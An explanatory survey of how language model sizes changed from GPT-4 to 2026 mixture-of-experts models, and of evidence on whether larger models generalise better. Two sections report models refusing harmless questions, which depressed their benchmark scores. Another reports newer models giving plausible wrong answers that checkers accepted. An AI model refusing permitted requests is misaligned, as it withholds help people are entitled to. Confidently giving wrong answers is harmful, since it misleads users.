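Erdil assumed that an hour on an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3. At GPT-4o's price, each chip has to produce 300,000 tokens an hour, or 83 a second across all users, to cover that cost. Erdil then modelled running costs to estimate how large a model could be and still sell at that price for a profit while giving every user more than 100 tokens a second. The estimate was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, and Erdil warned that it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

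The estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is less certain, because with a very efficient setup Anthropic might have broken even at that price and speed with a model as large as GPT-4. The lower estimate assumes that the company charged well above its costs. Both estimates also depend on the unconfirmed size of GPT-4 and on the assumption that the newer models use the same fraction of their parameters for each token as GPT-4.

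Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide firmer evidence. By late 2024, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks, though each had less than a tenth of GPT-4's estimated size.

### Why the leading models shrank

Erdil attributes much of the change to the surge in demand after ChatGPT. Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it, so once a model has processed more than about three times as many tokens as it trained on, running it has taken more computation than training it. A popular model soon passes that point, so developers can save computation overall by training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Meta did this openly with Llama 3, training the 70-billion-parameter version on more than seven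 times as much text as the Llama 2 model of the same size.

Developers also used distillation, which trains a small model to match a larger one. The small model can learn from the larger model's output text or from its probabilities for each possible next token. Erdil thought, without direct evidence, that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled.

The switch to the Chinchilla rule had also reduced model sizes, but only once, because the optimal size under the rule still rises with compute.

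Two newer practices added to the pressure for smaller models. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and may produce ten hidden tokens for each visible one. At 55 tokens a second, the user of such a model sees only five tokens a second, which makes a smaller, faster model more attractive. Companies also began to use computation to generate training text, which increases the total computation used for a model without adding parameters.

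Erdil does not estimate how much each cause contributed. The shift to longer training is the best documented, because Meta published both the sizes of its models and the amounts of text used to train them.

### How a mixture of experts works

Developers of open-weight models then made them much larger again, but mostly as mixtures of experts. In a dense Transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward block in each layer. A mixture of experts replaces most of these blocks with many separate ones, the experts, and adds a router, which is a small grid of weights. Each such layer handles a token in four steps:

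1. The router multiplies the token's list of numbers by its weights, which gives one score per expert.
2. It selects the few experts with the highest scores, and the rest do no work for this token.
3. Each selected expert transforms the list as an ordinary feed-forward block would.
4. The layer adds up the results, weighted by the scores, and usually adds the output of a shared expert that processes every token.

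As a formula, for a token's list x,

output = shared(x) + Σ gᵢ · expertᵢ(x)

where the sum covers only the selected experts and gᵢ is the weight that the router gives to expert i. The next layer has its own router and experts.

*Total parameters* are all the parameters in a model, and *active parameters* are those that process any one token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives an unusually complete parameter count for its model, which is aimed at Indian languages. The model has 23 layers with experts. Each of these layers has 128 routed experts of 9,977,856 parameters each and one shared expert of 19,955,712, and the router selects six routed experts per token.

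all experts: (128 × 9,977,856 + 19,955,712) × 23 = 29.83 billion

experts used per token: (6 × 9,977,856 + 19,955,712) × 23 = 1.84 billion

The rest of the model, including attention and embeddings, adds 1.92 billion parameters to both the total and active counts, bringing them to 31.75 billion and 3.75 billion. Its developers also quote 3.31 billion active parameters, following Nvidia's convention of leaving out the input embeddings.

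Adding experts raises a model's total parameter count without raising its active count. The developers of A.X K2, a Korean model unrelated to Kimi K2, increased the routed experts per layer from 192 to 256, while the active count stayed at 33 billion parameters (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). The layer sizes in the report imply that the extra experts add roughly 170 billion parameters, bringing the total to 688 billion.

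The main drawback of this design is the memory it requires, because the model may use any of its experts for the next token. *HyPAIC* (2026), a paper on computer hardware, calculates that the trillion parameters of Kimi K2.5 take up 562.5 GB even in a compact format of about four and a half bits each. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 900 GB.

Training is also harder to organise. If a router sends most tokens to a few experts, the others learn little and the chips holding them sit idle, so developers add methods to spread the tokens more evenly.

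### Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and Mistral Large 4

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 and Kimi K3 a year later. The French company Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and the weights at the end of that month.

| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total parameters | 1.04 trillion | 2.8 trillion | about 1.05 trillion |
| Active parameters | 32.6 billion | 104 billion | 49 billion |
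| Active share | 3.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |
| Routed experts per layer | 384 | 896 | 128 |
| Routed experts used per token | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot explains how it chose the model's sparsity, defined as the total number of experts divided by the number used. It trained small models with the same number of active parameters but different numbers of experts, and found that higher sparsity gave a lower loss. To reach a loss of 1.5, a model with a sparsity of 8 needed 1.69 times as much compute as one with a sparsity of 48, and a model with a sparsity of 32 needed 1.15 times as much. Moonshot stopped at 48 because more experts would have complicated the hardware setup. The test runs used on the order of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP, while Kimi K2 itself took about 3 × 10²⁴ by the usual formula, with active parameters as N, so Moonshot relied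 on a large extrapolation.

The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) confirms that the second model has 104 billion active parameters and uses 16 of its 896 routed experts for each token. The model card from Kimi, Moonshot's model brand, also lists two shared experts. K3 has 56 routed experts for every one it uses, up from 48 in K2, so it is sparser by that measure. Yet it uses a larger share of its parameters for each token, because its total parameter count grew 2.7-fold and its active count 3.2-fold. Moonshot therefore did more than add experts that seldom run. *Kimi K3* reports about 2.5 times better "scaling efficiency" than K2, but this figure combines the effects of changes to the architecture, the training methods and the data.

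With Large 4, Mistral, by contrast, increased its model's total parameter count by more than half but its active count by only a fifth. The previous version had 675 billion total and 41 billion active parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*.

News reports disagree on the number of active parameters. Franzen gave 49 billion at the preview, and three weeks later Stanciuc (2026) gave 52 billion for the same model in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Maier (2026) explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* that the larger figure includes the embedding and output layers.

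Price alone is also a poor indicator of a model's size. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3 (Kimi, 2026). Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost the same in 2024, when Erdil estimated that it had 400 billion parameters, a seventh of K3's total. Newer chips and sparser designs had made it possible to offer a larger model at the same price.

### Tokens per parameter, counted two ways

Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token, and it was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That is about 480 tokens per active parameter, or about 15 per total parameter. The Chinchilla rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, so K2's training text was about 24 times the recommended amount counting only active parameters, or about three-quarters of it counting all of them.

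The rule cannot be used to choose between the two, because DeepMind derived it from dense models. For K2's training compute, it gives a dense model with about 159 billion parameters, trained on 3.2 trillion tokens. K2 has about a fifth as many active parameters as that model and more than six times as many in total. Comparisons between a mixture of experts and older models therefore need both counts, because the active count determines most of the computation per token and the total determines the memory needed.

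Definitions of a "large" language model are also ambiguous about whether to count total or active parameters. The Indian-language model exceeds Zhao and colleagues' 10-billion-parameter threshold if all its parameters are counted, but falls well short if only the active ones are.

Papers from 2026 also differ in what they report. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* lists both counts, whereas a table in *HyPAIC* relates test scores to total parameters and has no column for active ones. In that table, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rises with the total:

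| Model | Type | Total parameters | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 70B | dense | 70 billion | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | dense | 405 billion | 73.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | mixture of experts | 1 trillion | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | mixture of experts | 1.6 trillion | 87.5% |

The pattern does not hold for active parameters. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion per token, less than half as many as the smallest Llama in the table, and scores 21 points higher. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the newer models were also trained on newer data with newer methods.

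All four models have open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the sizes of their leading models, so a history that uses only disclosed figures increasingly describes open-weight models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes Moonshot's K3 as the largest open-weight model up to then. When Moonshot released K3, it acknowledged that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose sizes are unknown.

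### Estimating size from what a model knows

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates the size of closed models from how many obscure facts they can recall. Earlier experiments found that Transformers store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that can recall many unrelated facts must therefore have at least a certain number of parameters, regardless of its hardware or price.

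The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, of which 1,311 remained after Li removed ambiguous ones. Some ask for the year in which an institution was founded. Others name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one related paper, system, institution or co-author. Li put the questions to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a straight line:

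accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + constant

Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to a model's score, and the fitted line explained 91% of the variation (R² = 0.91). Li estimated a closed model's size by solving the equation for the parameter count that matches its score. To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. The typical error was a factor of 1.5, but the 90% prediction interval extends 3.2-fold in either direction.

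Among the 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This fits the idea that facts are spread over all the experts, including those that are inactive for any given token.

The interval is wide because a difference of 8 points in accuracy changes the estimated size by a factor of 3.2. Scores can move that far for reasons other than size. When DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned before answering, its score rose by 17.3 points, which multiplied its estimated size by 12 even though its actual size was the same. The estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes this drop to the later versions refusing to answer more often and treats their estimates as lower bounds.

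The choice of questions may also make the fit look better than it is. Li sorted the questions using six reference models of increasing capability and dropped any that a weaker model answered correctly but a stronger one did not. This removes badly worded questions, but it also favours questions on which larger models do better.

Li's best estimates are 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (interval 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (interval 1.1 to 11.2 trillion). Only two open models above a trillion parameters anchor this end of the fitted line, so the true uncertainty is greater than these intervals show. GPT-4's score of 68.6% and GPT-4o's score of 65.4% correspond to about 620 and 390 billion parameters. Erdil's figures for the two models, 1.8 trillion and 200 billion, both lie within Li's intervals. Both methods indicate that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4, but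 Erdil's figures imply a ninefold reduction and Li's less than a twofold one.

### Whether facts compress

The "Densing Law", which Li cites from Huang and colleagues (2025), holds that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. Li illustrates it with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on standard benchmarks. Under the law, that tenfold reduction should take about one year rather than three.

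Li accepts the law for skills such as reasoning and following instructions, which better training can pack into fewer parameters, but not for facts. Storing the year a university was founded takes about nine bits, even if the year is known to fall within the last 500, because no rule produces it.

To test this, Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If recall per parameter had followed the Densing Law, accuracy at a fixed size would have risen by about 1.3 points a month. It rose by 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. This rules out the Densing rate for this kind of knowledge but not slower improvement, since at the upper end of the interval recall per parameter would still double about every 14 months.

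An experiment in *Kimi K2* suggests that rephrasing training text can improve a model's recall without making the model larger. Moonshot continued training an early version of the model on encyclopaedia text and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.8% after ten passes over the original text and 28.9% after one pass over ten rephrased versions. The number of parameters limits how many facts a model can hold, but training affects how much of that capacity it uses.

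The Densing Law and Li's result are compatible because a small new model can match a large old one at solving problems and still store far fewer obscure facts.

### How the forecasts fared

In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. The available estimates support this prediction but are too uncertain to confirm it. Li's best estimates are 2.0 trillion parameters each for GPT-5 and Grok 4, 3.0 trillion for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 847 billion for Claude Opus 4.1, and the interval for each includes GPT-4's supposed 1.8 trillion. All four scored higher than GPT-4 on the test used for these estimates, though Claude Opus 4.1 did so only when it reasoned before answering.

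Erdil also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would grow less than tenfold in the three years after that generation appeared, or until about 2028. GPT-5.5 is estimated to be only 2.4 times as large as GPT-5. But Moonshot's models grew 2.7-fold in one year, and at that rate they would grow tenfold in about 28 months.

### Average sizes and training compute

Very large models have also raised the mean size of downloaded open models, from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20 billion in 2025, while the median barely moved. A small share of downloads can produce such a gap. If 2% of downloads were of models with a trillion parameters and the rest were of models below a billion, the mean would be about 20 billion.

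Training compute has meanwhile continued to grow fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020 and reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. If developers had followed the Chinchilla rule with dense models, the growth in compute would have made the models 2.2 times larger each year. Yet even Kimi K3 uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3, which used all 175 billion. Kimi K2 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3. The whole increase came from training on 52 times as many tokens, since Kimi K2 has less than a fifth as many active parameters.

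## Whether larger language models generalise better, 2020 to 2026

Image networks could fit their training pictures perfectly, but a language model reads most of its training text only once. Its training loss therefore mostly measures how well it predicts text it has not seen before, and stays close to the loss on text held back from training. Brown and colleagues found that for GPT-3 the gap between the two losses hardly grew with model size or training time. They attributed most of the gap to one set of text being harder than the other.

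Large language models generalise well in the sense that the gap between their training and test performance is small, and few researchers dispute this. They disagree about whether a lower loss leads to better performance on new tasks, whether scores hold up when the questions are altered, and how many test questions had leaked into the training text. Much of the evidence comes from models that differ in data and training methods as well as size, so the effect of size is hard to isolate.

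### One recipe at eight sizes

The GPT-3 experiments varied little besides model size. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. They adjusted the batch size and learning rate to suit each model. The table gives accuracy for four of them. The input included worked examples in every row except the last.

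| Test | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 7.0% | 32.1% | 57.5% | 71.2% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the best ending) | 33.5% | 54.9% | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 22.0% | 57.0% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| LAMBADA without examples | 42.7% | 63.6% | 72.5% | 76.2% |

The two LAMBADA rows show that worked examples lowered the smallest model's score by 21 percentage points and raised the largest model's by 10, so the larger model was better at picking up the task from its input. One would not have expected this from a lower loss alone. The improvement with size was not perfectly steady, since the model with 760 million parameters scored 63.2% with examples, higher than the model with 1.3 billion.

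Larger models did not do better on every task. GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and none of the eight models could reverse the letters of a word. The table probably understates what a large model can do with enough data, because all eight models were trained on the same amount of text. The largest had 1.7 training tokens per parameter, compared with 2,400 for the smallest.

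Leaked test questions could also have favoured the larger models, which can memorise more. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove test items from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged every test example that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored GPT-3 on the remainder. For a quarter of the benchmarks, more than half of the examples were flagged, yet most scores barely changed. Accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, fell by 3 points. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar fall, which suggests that the flagged questions were easier rather than memorised. The researchers acknowledge that the check could miss the effect of memorisation if the remaining questions happened to be easier.

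Arithmetic gives cleaner evidence because most of the problems were new to the model. GPT-3 solved 80.2% of 2,000 three-digit additions, only 17 of which appeared in its training text. It also made mistakes, such as failing to carry a one, that a model relying on memorised answers would be unlikely to make.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

The 13-billion-parameter model solved fewer than 10% of those three-digit additions. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many jumps of this kind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If such abilities were common, large models would generalise differently from small ones, and researchers could learn little from tests on small models about what a larger one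 could do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others. An exact-match test gives credit only if all L tokens are right, so the score is

accuracy = p^L

If a five-token answer counts only when every token is correct, raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the score from 3% to 33%, and raising it to 0.95 lifts the score to 77%. The underlying skill improves gradually, but the score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, the improvement with size became smooth. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities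 on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. They produced "emergent" abilities in image networks too by choosing similar metrics.

The same calculation applies roughly to the three-digit additions. If an answer has three digits and each is right independently, 80.2% of sums correct corresponds to 93% accuracy per digit, and 10% corresponds to 46%. On that assumption, the larger model's accuracy per digit was about twice the smaller one's, a big improvement but much smaller than the eightfold rise in correct sums.

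This reply is convincing about the shape of the curves. The gains are no less useful, though, because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Jumps also remain hard to forecast, because forecasters must already have a smoother measure of the same skill and know how many steps the task requires.

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On a few tasks, accuracy fell as models grew. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find examples, and McKenzie and colleagues analysed the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). One task asked models to end a famous quotation with a different word. Larger models had learned the quotation better and were more likely to give the usual ending despite the instruction. Another task inserted "not" into multiple-choice questions, and many models answered as if the word were absent.

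The contest had tested models with up to 280 billion parameters. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues at Google tried the same tasks on PaLM, whose largest version had 540 billion parameters and about five times as much training compute. Accuracy still declined steadily on only four of the 11 tasks. It fell and then rose again at the largest size on six, and rose throughout on the other. The researchers suggested that these tasks contain an easier "distractor" task, such as completing the quotation. A small model can do neither task and guesses, a medium-sized one does the distractor, and only a large one does the intended task. Giving the model a single worked example, or asking it to reason in steps, reduced the problem further.

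The contest rewarded people for finding tasks on which larger models did worse, so it shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. On some of them, performance improved again at still larger sizes, so extrapolating a decline is no more reliable than extrapolating an improvement. The other four tasks had no known size at which performance began to improve. Even where performance does recover, a developer choosing between a medium-sized model and a slightly larger one may still get worse results from the larger one.

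### Guarantees for language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) extended compression bounds, which had given useful guarantees for image classifiers, to language models. The bounds need independent examples, and neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the researchers had to treat each whole document as one example. The bounds also need a limit on the loss, but a language model's loss has none, since the model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. The researchers limited the loss by mixing a small, equal chance for every token into the predictions.

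The bound was useful only for models trained in a heavily restricted form that compresses well. For a restricted model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, it guaranteed that the token the model rated most probable would be wrong at most 96.4% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. It also guaranteed a loss of at most 12.1 bits per token, and the model's measured loss on held-back text was 10.5 bits. An ordinary model had a lower measured loss of 4.35 bits, but its bound was above 70 bits, too high to be informative. The restricted models often wrote ungrammatical text.

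Lotfi and colleagues trained models of five sizes on the same data and concluded that larger models have better generalisation bounds, but their figures only weakly support this.

| Parameters | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Bound on top-1 error | Bound on top-100 error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 124 million | 12.12 | 96.41% | 58.34% |
| 354 million | 11.96 | 95.99% | 58.40% |
| 458 million | 11.95 | 96.69% | 58.49% |
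| 773 million | 12.10 | 96.17% | 59.25% |
| 849 million | 12.01 | 96.51% | 58.89% |

The bound on the loss is lower for all four larger models than for the smallest, but by less than 0.2 bits, and it does not fall steadily with size. The bound on top-100 error, which counts a prediction as wrong if the correct token is not among the 100 most probable, is lowest for the smallest model. The researchers had tuned the smallest model most thoroughly, so the larger ones might do better with equal tuning. The table does show that the guarantees did not collapse when the number of parameters rose sevenfold.

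A later method treats each token as a data point and bounds the error in predicting it from the text before it. Because training sets contain far more tokens than documents, the models need less compression. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) used this method in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* to obtain informative bounds for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

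Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound and applied it to models trained in the Chinchilla proportion of about 20 tokens per parameter. Leaving out a negligible term, their result is

test loss ≤ training loss + C · ln V + Σ · √C + √(2C) + q

C = (N / D) · b · ln 2

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, V is the number of different tokens, and b is the number of bits used to store each parameter. Σ reflects how much the loss varies from token to token, and q is the loss added by storing the parameters in so few bits. The guarantee applies to the compressed copy of the model, with its predictions slightly smoothed as before.

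In the paper's example, V is 50,000 and b is 3, so C is about 1/9. The four added terms are then about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, or 1.8 in total. With a training loss of 2, the test loss cannot exceed about 3.8, while guessing would give a loss of 11. A loss of 2 is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to choosing among about 45. The bound is therefore informative but far above the losses that models achieve.

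The word "provably" in the title needs qualification. N/D is constant under the Chinchilla rule, so at a fixed number of bits the two largest terms do not shrink as models grow. Only the variation and storage terms shrink, and they make up about 0.13 of the 1.8 in the example. Finzi and colleagues found that both fell with size in the Pythia models, a family with public training data. They had to leave out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not compress properly.

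A second version of the bound improves more with size. It replaces the parameter count with an estimate of how much information the model has absorbed, calculated from the area between the loss curve during training and the final loss. In the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per training token fell as the models got larger. At Pythia's size, the second version gives a weaker guarantee than the first, and the researchers expected it to become stronger only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

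In both versions, the larger models also trained on proportionally more text, so neither isolates the effect of size. Both put an upper limit on the error in predicting the next token in text like the training text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that neither covers the quality of a whole generated answer or performance on an unfamiliar task.

### Freshly written test questions

To address the problem of leaked test items, researchers copied the ImageNet-V2 method and rewrote a benchmark from scratch. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this at the data company Scale AI for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems. People wrote the 1,205 problems in the new set, GSM1k, without help from any language model, and other people solved each one without seeing the intended answer. The team discarded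 problems where the two answers differed, and matched the new set to GSM8k in the number of steps and the size of the answers.

The two sets were very similar in difficulty. People asked to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are from before or outside the GSM8k era, also did about equally well on both sets.

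Some newer language models scored lower on the new problems, the worst by about 8 percentage points. Scores fell for nearly every size of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models, and to a lesser extent for models from the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families. The leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models lost little or nothing.

Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' success. Their developers might have removed test questions from the training data more carefully, or the models might be capable enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. The researchers leaned towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not fall, and the company seemed unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. This is reasonable, but it relies on one family of models, and Mistral Large may have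 differed from the smaller Mistral models in more than size.

A model could lose accuracy and still do more than recite answers. Phi-2 lost 6 points but solved over half of the new problems, about as many as a Llama 2 model with more than 25 times as many parameters. Leakage of test questions into the training data was only part of the cause. Models that gave the old test questions a higher probability tended to lose more accuracy, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training text and showed hardly any loss, while one of the worst-affected models gave the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data resembling the benchmark, or picked the version of a model that scored best on it.

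Changing only the numbers in GSM8k problems gives similarly mixed results. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that logic errors rose by 6 points for Gemma 2 2B and 4 points for a 7B Mistral model, but by about 1 point for GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B. Two other small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3 Mini, did 2 points better on the altered problems. The small models were at both ends of the range, so their training must matter at least as much as their size.

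*DCR* (2025) instead tries to correct scores for leakage by calculation. It lowers the GSM8K scores of Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters from 50.7% and 59.5% to 37.0% and 38.0%, which almost eliminates the larger model's lead. However, it does this by multiplying each raw score by one minus an estimated contamination rate, which was higher for the larger model. This assumes that the share of correct answers due to leakage equals the estimated contamination rate. The correction is probably too severe, because it takes 21.5 points from the larger model, whereas no model in the GSM1k study lost more than about 8 points on new problems.

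### Wrong answers in place of none

Accuracy does not measure what a model does when it does not know the answer. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested successive GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information, at varying levels of difficulty. They sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant replies included refusals and off-topic text.

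The newer and larger models were more often correct, but they also avoided far fewer questions, and often gave plausible but wrong answers instead. People checking the answers often accepted incorrect ones. The models still made some mistakes on easy questions, so users could not trust them completely at any level of difficulty.

Whether a larger model that avoids fewer questions is less reliable depends on the measure. Suppose a small model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and avoids 50, while a larger one gets 60 right, gets 35 wrong and avoids 5. The larger model gives more wrong answers, but they make up a smaller share of the answers it gives (37%, compared with 40%). Users who need an answer to every question will prefer the larger model, but those who can look things up elsewhere may prefer the smaller one.

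The study cannot show that size alone caused the change, because developers had also trained many of the later models to follow instructions and please human raters, which discourages unhelpful replies. The title mentions both size and this training, so accounts that mention only size are incomplete.

### Consistency on easy questions

By late 2026, AI had contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, but leading models still sometimes miscounted the objects in a picture. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models get easy questions right. The benchmark has 136 families of four closely related questions, such as the same puzzle with different names or a different layout. The Google team kept a family only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question.

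They ran each question six times on 18 models, then calculated the chance that a model is right on a single try and the chance that it is right on 16 tries in a row, four on each of the four questions in a family. The last column of the table shows what the second figure would be if every try were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries | All 16 if independent |
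|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% when they had to be right on all 16 tries. This requirement widened the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 from 6.6 points to 29.4, through the same arithmetic as in the dispute over emergence. The models did better than they would have if their errors had been independent, because their failures clustered on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

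Two features of the test make the scores look worse than they would in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and they did not hold people to the same standard of consistency. All four people solved the original question in only 86 of the 136 families, or 63%. That figure compares different people rather than repeated tries by one person, so it is not directly comparable with the models' scores, but 86% is not far below ordinary human performance.

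Larger tiers in each company's range were generally more consistent, but Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon beat the flagship Carbon, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the larger-tier Opus 5.5. The paper attributes the second result largely to Opus refusing harmless questions. Counting those refusals as correct would raise Opus's score to 67.4%, still just below Sonnet's uncorrected score. The companies do not publish these models' sizes, and a model's tier is only a rough guide to its size.

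The amount of reasoning before an answer mattered as much as the model's tier. Raising Claude Sonnet 5.5 from low to high effort lifted its consistency score from 35.3% to 67.6% without changing its parameters. Extra effort helped most with text and symbols. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and algorithmic questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%. Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In another 8%, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle and overlooked the altered detail, much as models in the Inverse Scaling Prize had completed the familiar quotation.

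### Small new models against large old ones

*On the Slow Death of Scaling*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, challenges the reliance on size, arguing that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, a blog post about the essay, repeats two of her examples: Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that such cases were part of a trend.

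Neither pair differs in size alone. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers in Abu Dhabi used 3.5 trillion. The refitted Chinchilla formula, although it describes different text, gives a sense of how much the extra tokens could explain:

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) | Predicted loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | 1,900 | 7.2 × 10²³ | 2.02 |
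| Falcon 180B | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.93 |

By the formula, Falcon should have done better than Llama 3 despite its shorter training. Llama 3's advantage must therefore come largely from things the formula leaves out, such as better text, tokenisation and training after the main run. This supports Hooker's claim that neither parameter count nor compute predicts which of two models from different developers will do better. But a larger model trained the same way can still do better. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the same 15 trillion tokens as the small one, and the larger model scored higher on Meta's standard benchmarks.

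The best case against Hooker comes from comparing models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. GPT-3 was trained in eight sizes this way, and the largest did best on most tasks. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) adds that most researchers looked to new architectures for progress before the 2020s, and that large gains came after developers turned to scale. But developers also improved their data and methods in those years, so the history alone can't show which change caused the gains. Small models also perform well partly because developers often distil them from larger ones, and that source of improvement would be lost if the field stopped building large models.

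Hooker and her critics are partly answering different questions. A company choosing among existing models can ignore the parameter count if it has reliable test results. A developer with a fixed recipe and enough data can still expect a larger model to do better on most tasks, at a higher price. The practitioner's essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) takes a similar position. It calls it "obviously true at some level" that bigger models trained with more compute improve, but warns that the details are harder than the scaling laws suggest.
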